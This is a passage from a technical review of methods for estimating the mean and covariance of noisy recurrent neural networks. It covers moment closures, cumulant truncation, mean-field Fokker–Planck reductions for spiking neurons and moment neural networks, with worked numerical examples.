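Jacot (2026), in *Polynomial Speedup in Diffusion Models with the Multilevel Euler-Maruyama Method*, used networks of different sizes as levels. Diffusion models generate an image by simulating a noisy system whose drift is a large neural network. Jacot replaced that network with smaller ones at most steps, with occasional random corrections from the large one. This reached the same error in as little as a quarter of the computing time, with the best of 15 random choices of when to correct. The error was measured on individual images, so the gain for a mean or covariance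 may differ.

Two resting states also cause trouble for multilevel Monte Carlo, because a fine and a coarse run with the same noise can end up near different resting states, and their difference is then as large as the state itself. *Higher-order spring-coupled multilevel Monte Carlo method for invariant measures* (2024) adds a term that pulls the two runs towards each other and corrects for it with weights, as in importance sampling. In tests on systems with two and three resting states, the convergence rates matched the theory. However, the differences became more heavy-tailed at the finer levels, which makes their variance, and so the number of runs needed, harder to estimate.

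## Moment equations and the assumptions that close them

The mean and covariance of a noisy network follow differential equations. For a linear network, these can be solved without simulating random runs or computing the probability density. For a nonlinear network, they contain other unknown averages, and the equations for those averages contain still more. A *moment closure* ends the chain by assuming a shape for the distribution, which allows the unknown averages to be written in terms of the mean and covariance.

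### An endless chain of equations

For the network dx = (−x + W h(x) + b) dt + G dB, multiplying the Fokker–Planck equation by a function g(x) and integrating over all states shows how the average of g(x) changes. With g(x) = xᵢ, this gives back the mean equation dμ/dt = −μ + W E[h(x)] + b. With g(x) = xᵢxⱼ, subtracting the change in μᵢμⱼ leaves the equation for the covariance,

dC/dt = −2C + WKᵀ + KWᵀ + D,  K = E[x h(x)ᵀ] − μ E[h(x)]ᵀ.

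The entry Kᵢⱼ is the covariance between the state of neuron i and the rate of neuron j. Both equations are exact.

If h(x) = x, then E[h(x)] = μ and K = C, so the moment equations are closed. Setting the right-hand side of the second equation to zero gives the Lyapunov equation again.

For h = tanh, E[h(x)] and K are new unknowns. One can derive an equation for E[tanh xⱼ] in the same way, with g(x) = tanh xⱼ. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so this equation contains E[xⱼ tanh² xⱼ], E[tanh³ xⱼ] and the averages of tanh² xⱼ tanh xₖ for every neuron k that drives neuron j. Each of these needs an equation too. In the tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB, the first two steady-state equations for even powers of x are

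E[x²] = 2 E[x tanh x] + 2,
E[x⁴] = 2 E[x³ tanh x] + 6 E[x²].

The first equation is the weak-form condition for g = x²/2, which the exact density satisfies, and the second holds because 76 = 2 × 20 + 36. But each equation brings two new unknowns, so the equations alone never determine the variance. Choosing a polynomial for h does not help either. If h is the square function, for example, the equation for a moment of order N contains moments of order N + 1.

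Cseke, Schnoerr and colleagues (2015), in *Expectation propagation for continuous time stochastic processes*, write down this chain of moment equations for general drift and diffusion, including noise whose strength depends on the state. They close it by setting all cumulants above a chosen order to zero. Choosing order two amounts to assuming a Gaussian distribution.

### Gaussian closure

Hennequin and Lengyel assume that the potentials of any two neurons, at the same time or at different times, are jointly Gaussian. They base this on the central limit theorem, since a potential is a sum over many inputs, smoothed over time, and such sums tend to be Gaussian if the inputs are weakly correlated.

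Under this assumption the mean rate of neuron j is a one-dimensional integral,

E[h(xⱼ)] = ∫ h(μⱼ + σⱼt) φ(t) dt,  σⱼ² = Cⱼⱼ.

The covariance Kᵢⱼ looks like a two-dimensional integral, but one can simplify it in two steps. First split the deviation of neuron i from its mean into a multiple of neuron j's deviation, with the factor Cᵢⱼ/Cⱼⱼ, and a remainder. For jointly Gaussian variables the remainder is independent of xⱼ and contributes nothing. Then integrate by parts over xⱼ. The result is

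Kᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ γⱼ,  γⱼ = E[h′(xⱼ)].

The covariance between potential i and rate j is the covariance between the two potentials times the average slope of h at neuron j. Putting this into the covariance equation gives, in the steady state,

AC + CAᵀ = D,  A = I − W diag(γ).

This generalised Lyapunov equation has the same form as the one from linearisation, but it uses the average slope over the whole distribution instead of the slope at the resting state. Since γ depends on μ and C, one has to solve for all three together. Hennequin and Lengyel integrate the equations in time until the values stop changing. For 500 neurons, this means tracking 125,750 means, variances and covariances.

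For a ReLU, the average slope is Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ), the fraction of time the neuron is above threshold. For the neuron dx = (−x + ½ ReLU(x)) dt + √2 dB, Gaussian closure gives a mean of 0.331 and a variance of 1.44, close to the exact values of 0.330 and 1.48, whereas linearisation gives a mean of 0.

One more step gives the covariance between two rates, which experimenters measure more often. Hennequin and Lengyel approximate it by a cubic polynomial in the correlation ρ of the two potentials. The polynomial is exact at ρ = ±1 and has the right slope at ρ = 0. For two ReLUs at threshold with unit variance and ρ = 0.5, it gives a covariance of 0.1477, compared with the exact value of 0.1453.

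### Tests on 500 neurons

Hennequin and Lengyel tested the closure on networks of 250 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. In the first network, each neuron's rate was proportional to the square of the amount by which its potential exceeded threshold, and was zero below threshold. One in five pairs of neurons was connected, and the connections were weak. Without recurrent connections, the noise would have given the potentials a standard deviation of 3 mV. Without noise, the potentials would have rested 1 to 4 mV above threshold, so the fluctuations often crossed it, and linearisation fails in this regime.

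They simulated 5,000 seconds of activity and compared the results with the closure's predictions. Mean rates, rate variances and rate correlations agreed very well. The rates had very skewed distributions, but the potentials were roughly Gaussian, and the method's assumption concerns only the potentials.

The second network had strong connections, and its activity would have grown uncontrollably without inhibition. Such a network amplifies noise along a few directions, so the neurons become strongly correlated and the central limit theorem no longer justifies the Gaussian assumption. Most potentials had clearly skewed distributions, with a longer negative tail. The predicted moments were somewhat off, by amounts Hennequin and Lengyel consider reasonably small. They show the comparison in scatter plots and give no percentages.

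Integrating the moment equations over T time steps for N neurons takes a number of operations proportional to TN³, because every step multiplies N × N matrices. Simulating K trials takes KTN² operations. By this count, a simulation of 500 neurons takes more operations than the moment equations once it needs more than about 500 trials, and 500 trials give a variance only to within about 6%. Simulation also requires drawing random numbers, which is slow. In all of Hennequin and Lengyel's examples, the closure was at least ten times faster than a simulation of decent accuracy. For much larger networks, the extra factor of N can make the closure slower than simulation, unless the covariance matrix has a simple structure.

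### One hump instead of two

The tanh example breaks the Gaussian assumption badly, because its exact density is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2. By symmetry the closure gives the correct mean of 0. The variance C has to satisfy

C (1 − 2γ) = 2,  γ = E[1 − tanh²(√C t)],

with t standard normal. The solution is C = 5.50, which is 8% below the exact value of 6. Linearisation at one resting state gave 2.40.

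The variance is this accurate because its equation depends on the shape of the distribution only through E[x tanh x], whose exact value is 2 and whose Gaussian value is 1.75. Other quantities are less accurate. For example, the closure gives 0.682 for the variance of the rate tanh x, while the exact value is 0.769. It also replaces the two humps of the density with a single peak at x = 0, where the exact density has a dip. The Gaussian density at that point is 0.170, and the exact density is 0.104.

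With weaker noise, the closure has more than one solution. At 0.5 dB instead of 2 dB, two mirror-image solutions have means of ±1.88 and a variance of 0.16, close to the exact values of ±1.87 and 0.17 for the states on each side. A third solution has mean 0 and variance 2.1, but the true variance over both sides is about 3.7. The starting values determine which solution one finds. Hennequin and Lengyel acknowledge that if a network has several resting states, their equations give the fluctuations around one of them and ignore the possibility of switching.

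Klinshov and Franović (2015), in *Mean-field dynamics of a random neural network with noise*, faced the same problem with far fewer equations. They studied excitatory neurons with random connections and assumed that their outputs are uncorrelated, which is reasonable in a large sparse network. This left two equations, one for the average rate and one for the variance of rates across the network. For weak noise and more than 100 neurons, the predicted average rate was usually within 5% of the simulated one.

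Klinshov and Franović's network has a low-activity and a high-activity state when the coupling is strong enough. The closure located both states in a network of 400 neurons, except close to the points where one of them disappears. In a network of 70 neurons, the high state was far from its predicted position and the fluctuations were much larger than predicted. Klinshov and Franović expect the network to switch randomly between the two states when they are close together, but left this to later work.

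### Lognormal closure

A Gaussian fits firing rates poorly because they cannot be negative. The fit is worse if the transfer function is *expansive*, meaning that it grows faster than in proportion to its input, as a square does. Chipman and Doiron (2026), in *Dynamic Mean Field Theories for Nonlinear Noise in Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, point out that the Gaussian assumption is then inconsistent. Squaring a Gaussian input produces a rate distribution with a long upper tail, and these rates are the next inputs.

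Chipman and Doiron's model has two variables, the average rates of an excitatory and an inhibitory population. The model squares the whole input, including its noise, so the equations contain squared noise. Chipman and Doiron replace this squared noise with a Gaussian process that has the same mean and correlations. Even after this replacement, the five equations for the means and second moments contain third moments.

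To close them, Chipman and Doiron assume that the two rates are jointly lognormal, which means that their logarithms are jointly Gaussian. For a lognormal variable r,

E[r³] = (E[r²]/E[r])³,

and the mixed third moments have similar formulas. If r has mean 1 and variance 1, this gives a third moment of 8, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 4.

The argument about tails is not by itself a reason to prefer the lognormal closure to the Gaussian. For example, the square of a Gaussian variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 has a third moment of 2.73. Gaussian closure gives 2.53 and lognormal closure gives 2.96, so their errors are similar. The evidence for the lognormal therefore comes from Chipman and Doiron's simulations, in which it considerably reduced the errors in the third moments.

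Their full theory also followed the simulated network better than linearisation did. It tracked the temporary changes in the variance after a stimulus, and its steady-state error was smaller when the noise was strong. The most telling test was whether it could predict the input at which the network begins to oscillate by itself. Noise moves this point to a weaker excitatory input under lognormal closure and to a stronger one under Gaussian closure. Simulations that started near the noiseless threshold began to oscillate early, as lognormal closure predicts. Linearisation around a fixed point cannot produce the oscillation. Chipman and Doiron suggest that a good closure should preserve such changes in behaviour, but they admit that a closure is usually chosen by intuition and justified afterwards by its success.

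The theory drops the threshold and uses a plain square, so it holds only while the input stays positive. If the input becomes negative, the equations diverge from the simulation and are less accurate than linearisation. The theory therefore cannot describe a population that suddenly falls silent. For a logistic transfer function, Chipman and Doiron use a third-order Taylor polynomial, which works until the input leaves the range where the polynomial is accurate. Noise that changes slowly also makes the results inaccurate.

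An expansive function can cause a more basic failure, in which the closure finds a steady state that does not exist. Consider dx = (−x + x²/4) dt + √2 dB. Gaussian closure gives a steady state with mean 0.32 and variance 1.19. But beyond x = 4 the drift is positive and grows without limit, so the state eventually escapes to infinity. By Kramers' formula, escape takes on the order of 100 time units. The closure's answer roughly describes the neuron before then, but the closed equations give no sign that it will escape.

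### Ly's alternative

Barreiro and Ly also assume that each pair of neurons has jointly Gaussian states, but they start from each neuron's state written as a weighted sum over its past input, rather than from the Fokker–Planck equation. They multiply the sums for two neurons and average the product. The result contains correlations between rates at different times. To avoid computing these, they treat values at different times as uncorrelated. They also count only direct connections in each formula. This leaves (N² + 3N)/2 equations for N neurons, or 1,325 for 50 neurons, which can be solved by repeated substitution.

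Tests of the method used networks of 2, 50 and 100 neurons with sigmoid rate functions, correlated noise and widely varying parameters. The means agreed with simulation even at the strongest coupling. The variances and covariances were accurate for weak coupling, but at the strongest coupling the method overestimated the variances in the 50-neuron network. The assumption about time had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. When the time constants in a network ranged from 0.5 to 5, the error showed no trend with the time constant. The error grew faster than linearly with coupling strength and hardly depended on the number of neurons.

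Barreiro and Ly also derived a Gaussian closure from the Fokker–Planck equation and compared it with their own method on a 50-neuron network. The two gave equally good means, but theirs gave better variances and much better covariances. This comparison is not a fair test of Hennequin and Lengyel's closure, because the version that Barreiro and Ly tested fixes the correlation between two neurons inside the integrals at the correlation of their background noise. Hennequin and Lengyel's equations use the actual correlation, including the part that the connections create.

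The two-neuron circuit in which neuron 1 drives neuron 2 through a ReLU has an exact answer and shows the difference. The noise on the two neurons is independent, so Barreiro and Ly's Fokker–Planck version leaves out the effect of neuron 1 on the variance of neuron 2 altogether:

| Method | Variance of neuron 2 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.153 |
| Linearisation at the kink | 1 or 1.5 |
| Barreiro and Ly's Fokker–Planck closure | 1 |
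| Hennequin and Lengyel's Gaussian closure | 1.125 |
| Barreiro and Ly's own method | 1.170 |

The last two are both close, with errors of 2.4% and 1.5% in opposite directions. Nobody seems to have compared them on a large network.

Barreiro and Ly's method has a weakness that Hennequin and Lengyel's lacks. For some random networks it did not converge, or it returned a covariance matrix that was not positive definite. Such a matrix gives some weighted sum of the neurons a variance that is zero or negative, so it is useless as an estimate. Hennequin and Lengyel update the covariance in small steps of the form

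C → (I − εA) C (I − εA)ᵀ + εD,

and this can never produce a negative variance.

### Why keeping more cumulants is not a simple remedy

The Gaussian closure ignores skewness and heavy tails. To capture them, one can also keep the third and fourth cumulants and set the higher ones to zero. Cseke and colleagues suggest tracking moments up to order four for better accuracy, even if one needs only the mean and covariance. But no probability distribution has a nonzero third or fourth cumulant if all its higher cumulants are zero.

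The reason lies in the *cumulant generating function*, the logarithm of E[eˢˣ]. Its power series in s has the cumulants as coefficients:

ln E[eˢˣ] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 + κ₄s⁴/24 + …

Setting all cumulants above some order to zero turns this series into a polynomial. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that no distribution gives a polynomial of degree three or higher. The precise statement in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) rules out any distribution for which the function equals such a polynomial near s = 0.

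For truncation at order four, a short argument shows what goes wrong. Suppose that x has mean 0, variance κ₂ and fourth cumulant κ₄, and that all other cumulants are zero. Then

E[eˢˣ] = exp(κ₂s²/2 + κ₄s⁴/24).

If κ₄ is negative, the right-hand side falls below 1 for large s. But eˢˣ is never less than 1 + sx, whose average is 1, so the left-hand side cannot be below 1. If κ₄ is positive, replacing s by an imaginary number it gives

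E[cos(tx)] = exp(−κ₂t²/2 + κ₄t⁴/24).

This exceeds 1 for large t, which is impossible for an average of cosines. A third cumulant on its own fails in the same way as a negative fourth cumulant, because the exponent becomes negative when s is large and has the right sign.

The same theorem holds in several variables. According to *A measure of non-Gaussianity for quantum states* (2008), the function corresponding to a truncated series must be negative somewhere, so it cannot be a density. Variables that are angles, such as the phases of oscillators, have a different kind of cumulant, called circular cumulants. According to *Ott-Antonsen ansatz is the only admissible truncation of a circular cumulant series* (2019), the only permitted truncation of these keeps just the first.

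The theorem gives no sizes for the neglected cumulants, and in the tanh example they are large. The second, fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants are 6, −32, 1,024 and −69,632. Setting κ₆ to zero is also inconsistent with κ₂ = 6 and κ₄ = −32, because it implies a sixth moment of 360. For any distribution, E[x²]E[x⁶] is at least E[x⁴]², so with E[x²] = 6 and E[x⁴] = 76 the sixth moment must be at least about 963. The exact value is 1,384. *Staying positive* (2026) turns this inequality into a general lower bound on κ₆ for symmetric distributions, which is about 603 here. A distribution that takes the values +q and −q with equal probability meets the bound exactly.

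Moments that no distribution could have are called *inadmissible*. Truncated equations can produce them because nothing in the equations enforces the inequalities that the moments of a distribution must satisfy. Even then, the estimated mean and variance may be good. *Checking the validity of truncating the cumulant hierarchy description* (2013) quotes Peter Hänggi and Peter Talkner, who wrote that neglecting higher cumulants "cannot be justified a priori". Comparison with simulations could still justify it afterwards. Truncation had worked well for coupled systems with infinitely many units, but its reliability for small arrays was still an open question in 2013.

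## Reducing the network to one-neuron Fokker–Planck equations

The *mean-field* approach keeps the full density of each neuron and simplifies the neuron's input, whereas moment closure assumes a shape for the distribution of the whole state. In a large network, each neuron adds up signals from many others. If these signals are weak and nearly independent, their sum behaves much like a constant plus noise. Replacing the sum with a constant plus white noise gives each neuron its own drift and diffusion, and a Fokker–Planck equation in only one variable. For 500 neurons, this means solving 500 one-dimensional equations instead of one equation in 500 dimensions.

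The strength of the noise is unknown at first, because it depends on what the other neurons do. The calculation therefore goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the mean μ and covariance C of the signals that the neurons send.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the summed inputs, μ̄ = Wμ + b and C̄ = WCWᵀ + Λ, where Λ comes from noise outside the network.
3. Solve the one-neuron equations with these inputs, and compute the mean and covariance of the signals from the solutions.
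4. Repeat from step 2 until the signals stop changing.

*The mean field approach for populations of spiking neurons* (La Camera, 2021) describes the method as reducing a circuit to a few parameters, typically the firing rates of groups of similar neurons.

The loop makes the Fokker–Planck equation nonlinear, because each neuron's drift and diffusion now depend on averages over the densities being solved for. A mixture of two solutions is generally no longer a solution, and there may be several stationary densities or none.

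### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Neuroscientists mostly use this method for neurons that send spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike. In the *leaky integrate-and-fire* model, the voltage V of a neuron follows

dV/dt = −LV + I(t)

until it reaches a threshold. The neuron then fires a spike, its voltage jumps to a reset value, and it stays inactive for a short refractory period. Moment Neural Network's *Tutorial on moment activation* uses a leak L of 0.05 per millisecond, a threshold of 20 mV, a reset of 0 mV and a refractory period of 5 ms.

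The input I(t) is a sum of spikes from other neurons. Carrillo and Roux (2025), in *Nonlinear partial differential equations in neuroscience*, a survey, give the usual calculation of its mean and variance. If each sender fires at random with rate ν, the number of its spikes in a short time has equal mean and variance. With C_E excitatory inputs of strength J_E and C_I inhibitory inputs of strength J_I, the summed input has

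mean (C_E J_E − C_I J_I) ν,  variance (C_E J_E² + C_I J_I²) ν

per unit of time. Excitation and inhibition cancel in the mean but add up in the variance. For example, take 2,700 excitatory and 2,300 inhibitory inputs that each fire five times a second and each move the voltage by 0.4 mV. The mean input is 0.8 mV per millisecond and the variance is 4 mV² per millisecond. The *diffusion approximation* replaces the spikes by white noise with these values:

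dV = (−LV + 0.8) dt + 2 dB.

Without the noise, the voltage would settle at 16 mV and the neuron would never fire.

### Threshold, reset and firing rate

In the Fokker–Planck equation, the density must be zero at the threshold, because a noisy path that comes very close to the threshold crosses it almost at once. The probability current out through the threshold is the firing rate, and the same current re-enters at the reset value.

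With a constant input, one can solve the stationary equation by hand. Measure the voltage as z, its distance from the resting value (here 16 mV) in units of the standard deviation it would have without a threshold (here 6.32 mV), and measure time in units of 1/L. Between spikes this gives dz = −z dt + √2 dB. Call the reset z_r and the threshold z_θ, and leave out the refractory period for the moment. The current −zp − dp/dz is 0 below the reset and equal to the firing rate r between the reset and the threshold. The solution that vanishes at the threshold is

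p(z) = r e^(−z²/2) ∫ e^(u²/2) du,

where the integral runs from z or z_r, whichever is larger, up to z_θ. The total probability must be 1, and this condition determines r. Going back to ordinary units and adding the refractory period gives the mean time between spikes:

T = T_ref + (1/L) ∫ Φ(u)/φ(u) du, with u from z_r to z_θ.

In the example, the threshold is at z = 0.63 and the reset is at z = −2.53. The integral is 2.69, so T is 58.8 ms and the neuron fires 17 times a second, entirely because of the noise.

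A similar double integral gives the variance of the time between spikes:

Var = (2/L²) ∫ [1/φ(u)] ∫₋∞ᵘ Φ(s)²/φ(s) ds du, with u again from z_r to z_θ.

The interval between spikes here has a variance Var of about 1,315 ms², or a standard deviation of 36 ms. Successive intervals are independent, so over a long time the variance of the spike count grows by Var/T³ per millisecond, where T is the mean interval. In one second, the neuron fires 17 spikes on average, with a variance of about 6.5. The Fano factor, which is the variance divided by the mean, is 0.38, so the neuron fires more regularly than the random inputs that drive it.

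### When the rate feeds back on itself

Suppose that all neurons in a population are alike and act on each other. In units where the threshold is 1, the reset is 0 and the noise is √2 dB, Carrillo and Roux write the drift as −v + bN, where N is the firing rate and b the total strength of the connections. A stationary rate then has to satisfy

1/N = ∫ Φ(u)/φ(u) du, with u from −bN to 1 − bN.

For b = 0 the rate is 0.478. If the neurons inhibit each other with b = −1, putting 0.478 into the right-hand side gives 0.269, which is too low because a rate of 0.478 makes the inhibition too strong. Further iterations give 0.352, 0.317, 0.331 and 0.326, and the rate converges to 0.327.

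For b = 2, there is no solution, because neurons driven at any assumed rate would fire faster than that rate. In such excitatory populations, the firing rate can become infinite in finite time, after which the equation in this form has no solution. *A stochastic Fokker–Planck equation for the mean-field limit* (Hambly, Petronilia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work on this blow-up, which depends on both the initial density and the coupling strength. The blow-up occurs because each spike in the model acts on all other neurons instantly. If there is a delay between a spike and its effect, solutions exist for all times.

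A delay can also prevent an inhibitory population from reaching a steady state. Carrillo and Roux trace the model to work by Brunel and Hakim about 25 years ago, which aimed to explain fast rhythms in strongly inhibitory networks. Each neuron fires only occasionally, yet the population oscillates at 30 Hz or more. The output statistics then change periodically, so there is no stationary mean to compute.

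More realistic neurons often have a second variable. Nicola, Ly and Campbell (2014), in *One-Dimensional Population Density Approaches to Recurrently Coupled Networks of Neurons with Noise*, studied neurons with a slow adaptation current that builds up with every spike, so the density depends on both voltage and adaptation. They integrated over the adaptation and kept only its average, which brings the equation back to one dimension. The one-dimensional equation removed most of the error in burst frequency that an earlier reduction to a few ordinary differential equations had produced. A further step replaces the density with its moments. *Self-consistent moment dynamics for networks of spiking neurons* (2025) does this without assuming a shape for the density. The method relies on most of the density's features dying out quickly. With a periodic input, systems of four and six moments reproduced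 the peaks in the firing rate that the full Fokker–Planck equation gives.

### What mathematicians have proved

Physicists used the equation with its threshold and reset long before anybody had shown that it describes the spiking model. The usual derivation does not carry over directly, since the jumps happen at random times that depend on the path itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous justification of the Fokker–Planck equations of neural networks*, closed this gap for one neuron with

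dX = −X dt + √2 dB,

threshold 1 and reset 0. They split the density according to how many spikes the neuron has fired so far. The part with no spikes yet obeys an ordinary equation that loses probability at the threshold. What it loses is the source, at the reset, for the part with one spike, and so on. Each equation in this chain is manageable, and the sum converges quickly enough for the properties of the parts to carry over. The result is that the density of the process solves the Fokker–Planck equation in the classical sense, with all the derivatives it needs away from the reset. The current at the threshold equals the sum of the probability densities of the first, second, third and later spike times, which confirms that it is the firing rate.

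Despite the paper's title, Liu and colleagues' theorem does not cover a network, because they could not yet let the drift or diffusion depend on the firing rate. They left that for later work.

Reducing the network to one neuron is a separate step, and Carrillo and Roux credit a 2015 paper with the first rigorous derivation. The resulting equation differs from the physicists' equation in that its diffusion is constant instead of growing with the firing rate. This is because of how the inputs are scaled. If a neuron has K inputs of strength b/K, their sum has mean bν and variance b²ν/K, which vanishes as K grows. The physicists' version describes neurons with a limited number of stronger inputs. For a network of a given size, one should keep the variance term.

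Noise that all neurons share does not average out, however large the network. Hambly and colleagues studied excitatory neurons with such common noise, gradual spike transmission and refractory periods of random length. As the number of neurons grows, the distribution of voltages approaches a unique density that remains random because it depends on the common noise. The usual firing rate does not exist, because the cumulative number of spikes per neuron is too irregular to have a derivative.

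### Moment activations

Ma and colleagues apply the mean-field step to layered noisy networks of the kind used in machine learning. Layer l follows

dx⁽ˡ⁾ = (−x⁽ˡ⁾ + W h(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + b) dt + √2 σₗ dB,

except that the first layer receives the network's input directly. The loop is unnecessary because signals travel only forwards. For each layer, the method replaces the signals from the layer below by white noise with mean μ̄ = Wμ + b and covariance C̄ = WCWᵀ + σₗ²I, where μ and C are the mean and covariance of those signals. The one-neuron equation is then

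d/dx [(−x + μ̄ᵢ) p] = σ̄ᵢ² d²p/dx²,  σ̄ᵢ² = C̄ᵢᵢ,

and its solution is a Gaussian with mean μ̄ᵢ and variance σ̄ᵢ².

Covariances need an equation for pairs. The noise on neurons i and j is √2 times a Brownian motion with covariance C̄, so the diffusion matrix is D = 2C̄. In the general Fokker–Planck equation, the mixed derivative occurs twice, once as ij and once as ji, each time with the factor ½. The stationary equation for the pair is therefore

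∂/∂xᵢ [(−xᵢ + μ̄ᵢ) p] + ∂/∂xⱼ [(−xⱼ + μ̄ⱼ) p] = σ̄ᵢ² ∂²p/∂xᵢ² + σ̄ⱼ² ∂²p/∂xⱼ² + 2C̄ᵢⱼ ∂²p/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Ma and colleagues print the last term without the factor 2, apparently a misprint that does not affect their later formulas. Multiplying the equation by (xᵢ − μ̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − μ̄ⱼ) and integrating shows that the covariance is half the coefficient of the mixed derivative. With the 2, the covariance is C̄ᵢⱼ, as in the Gaussian density they use next.

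The signals h(xᵢ) now have the mean and variance of a function of one Gaussian variable. For their covariances, Ma and colleagues avoid the two-dimensional integrals by *linear response*: they expand the covariance in the correlation ρᵢⱼ of the two inputs and keep the first term,

Cov(h(xᵢ), h(xⱼ)) ≈ χᵢχⱼρᵢⱼ,  χᵢ = ∫ h(μ̄ᵢ + σ̄ᵢt) t φ(t) dt.

The coefficient χ measures how strongly the signal follows its input. Integration by parts turns it into σ̄ times the average slope of h. Ma and colleagues call the resulting map from input mean and covariance to signal mean and covariance a *moment activation*, and a network built from such maps a *moment neural network*. For the ReLU and for the Heaviside function, a step from 0 to 1 at zero, the formulas are short. With α = μ̄/σ̄:

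| | Mean | Variance | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | μ̄Φ(α) + σ̄φ(α) | (μ̄² + σ̄²)Φ(α) + μ̄σ̄φ(α) − mean² | σ̄Φ(α) |
| Heaviside | Φ(α) | Φ(α)(1 − Φ(α)) | φ(α) |

The approximation always produces a valid covariance matrix, because the variance of a signal is never smaller than χ². It amounts to treating each signal as a linear function of its input plus independent noise.

The accuracy of linear response depends on the correlation ρ between the inputs. For two ReLUs at threshold with unit input variance, χ² is 0.25, so linear response gives a covariance of 0.25ρ. This is 0.0250 instead of the exact 0.0258 at ρ = 0.1, 0.125 instead of 0.1453 at ρ = 0.5, and −0.25 instead of −0.1592 at ρ = −1. The ReLU example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), contains such a pair with ρ = −1, so linear response gives half the correct variance for the sum that enters the second layer, 0.1817 instead of 0.3634.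 The moment activation of that layer then gives an output mean of 0.088 and a variance of 0.032, while the exact values are 0.1666 and 0.1229. The approximation should be much more accurate for networks whose hidden units are only weakly correlated.

### A check on two linear layers

The white-noise step itself can be tested without any nonlinearity. Take two neurons with equal time constants, the first driving the second with weight w:

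dx₁ = −x₁ dt + √2 s₁ dB₁,  dx₂ = (−x₂ + w x₁) dt + √2 s₂ dB₂.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the Lyapunov equation gives the exact answer. The variance of x₁ is s₁², the covariance is ws₁²/2, and

Var x₂ = w²s₁²/2 + s₂².

The moment rule, C̄ = WCWᵀ + σ²I, instead gives w²s₁² + s₂². For w = s₁ = s₂ = 1, this equals 2, while the true variance is 1.5.

The discrepancy arises because x₁ changes about as fast as the second neuron responds. The autocorrelation of x₁ decays as e^(−t), and the second neuron averages x₁ over roughly the same time, which removes half of the variance. If the first neuron had time constant τ and the same variance, the second would pick up a variance of w²s₁²τ/(1 + τ). This is 91% of what the moment rule gives for τ = 10, and 100% for a signal that does not change over time.

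The rule is therefore exact for the corresponding static network, in which a frozen random number takes the place of each noise process:

x₂ = w(x₁ + s₁z₁) + s₂z₂,

with z₁ and z₂ standard normal and x₁ now the fixed input. Ma and colleagues rewrite their own network in this form when they compare it with other methods. So the moment activations belong naturally to a static network with noise in every layer, and applied to the dynamical one they overstate the variance.

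The overstatement grows with depth. In a linear chain, the variance that noise contributes one layer later is only 1/2 of what the moment rule predicts. The fraction falls to 3/8 after two layers, 5/16 after three and 0.23 after six, at which point the rule overstates the contribution more than fourfold.

Nonlinear neurons show the same effect. In the two-neuron circuit with a ReLU, dx₂ = (−x₂ + ReLU(x₁)) dt + √2 dB₂, the exact variance of x₂ is 1.153. The moment rule gives 1.341, and Gaussian closure, which tracks the covariance between the two neurons over time, gives 1.125.

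The tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB, also breaks the assumption of independence, because the neuron's only input is its own signal. The mean-field loop treats this signal as outside noise of variance 4 Var(tanh x) and settles at a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4.63. The exact variance is 6, and Gaussian closure gives 5.50. The method would not normally be used for a single neuron, but the same error occurs in milder form wherever neurons have a few strong connections running in both directions.

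### Trained networks

Ma and colleagues tested their formulas on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with layers of 784, 392, 196, 96, 48, 24 and 10 units. They trained a moment network, put its weights into the noisy dynamical network, and simulated the dynamical network with the Euler–Maruyama method. They then compared the simulated output mean, variance and covariance for an input image with the moment network's predictions. The plots show good agreement for both ReLU and Heaviside units. They also checked the pair formula by sampling at correlations of 0.01 and 0.2, where linear response should be accurate. They report no error figures for either test. The agreement in the output variance is hard to reconcile with the linear chain, and they do not discuss correlations in time, so it would be worth repeating the simulation before relying on the variances.

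Their main interest is training. They fit only the output mean to the data. The covariance enters the forward calculation, but the training algorithm treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. Even so, the output covariance is larger for images that the network misclassifies, and larger for letters than for the digits it was trained on. The covariance separated the letters from the digits better than two common measures based on the output mean did.

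In regression tests on eight standard data sets, the ReLU version had a higher log-likelihood than all five competing methods on three and a lower one than all five on another three. The log-likelihood rewards predictions that are accurate and whose predicted uncertainty matches their actual errors. Ma and colleagues report the result for the best of three input noise levels. They also rescaled all the data to unit variance, which shifts the log-likelihood, so some of the larger gaps may reflect a difference in units.

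Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and inference with correlated neural variability*, built the same kind of network from integrate-and-fire neurons. The firing rate and the long-run variance of the spike count take the place of the mean and variance of the signal. Linear response again supplies the correlations:

ρ_out = χᵢχⱼρ_in,  χ = (σ̄/σ) ∂μ/∂μ̄,

where σ̄ is the size of the input noise, σ² the spike-count variance per unit time, and the derivative is that of the firing rate with respect to the mean input. For the neuron with 17 spikes a second, χ is 0.87, so two such neurons with an input correlation of 0.2 have spike counts with a correlation of 0.15. At an input correlation of 1 the formula gives 0.75, although two identical neurons with identical inputs and the same starting voltage always fire together.

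Time correlations also matter. The Fano factor of 0.38 describes counts over windows much longer than the 59 ms between spikes, but a receiving neuron with a leak of 0.05 per millisecond averages over only about 20 ms. Over short windows the Fano factor is closer to 1, so white noise based on the long-run value understates the fluctuations that the neuron receives from senders like this one.

After training, Qi and colleagues copied the weights into a simulated spiking network without further adjustment. With a loss function that uses only the mean, the test accuracies were as follows:

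| Data set | Hidden layers | Ordinary network | Moment network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 of 1,000 units | 98.85% | 98.68% | 98.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 1,000 units | 88.44% | 87.25% | 87.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 1,000 units | 60.36% | 55.17% | 52.53% |

With one hidden layer, the spiking network is exactly as accurate as the moment network predicts. With three, its accuracy is 2.6 percentage points lower than predicted, or 3.8 to 5.5 points lower when the loss function also uses the covariance. Errors that build up from layer to layer could explain the gap, but Qi and colleagues do not investigate the cause, and the CIFAR-10 images used with three layers are also harder to classify. Accuracy is a weak test of the covariance, since a classifier can pick the right class even when its covariance estimate is badly wrong.

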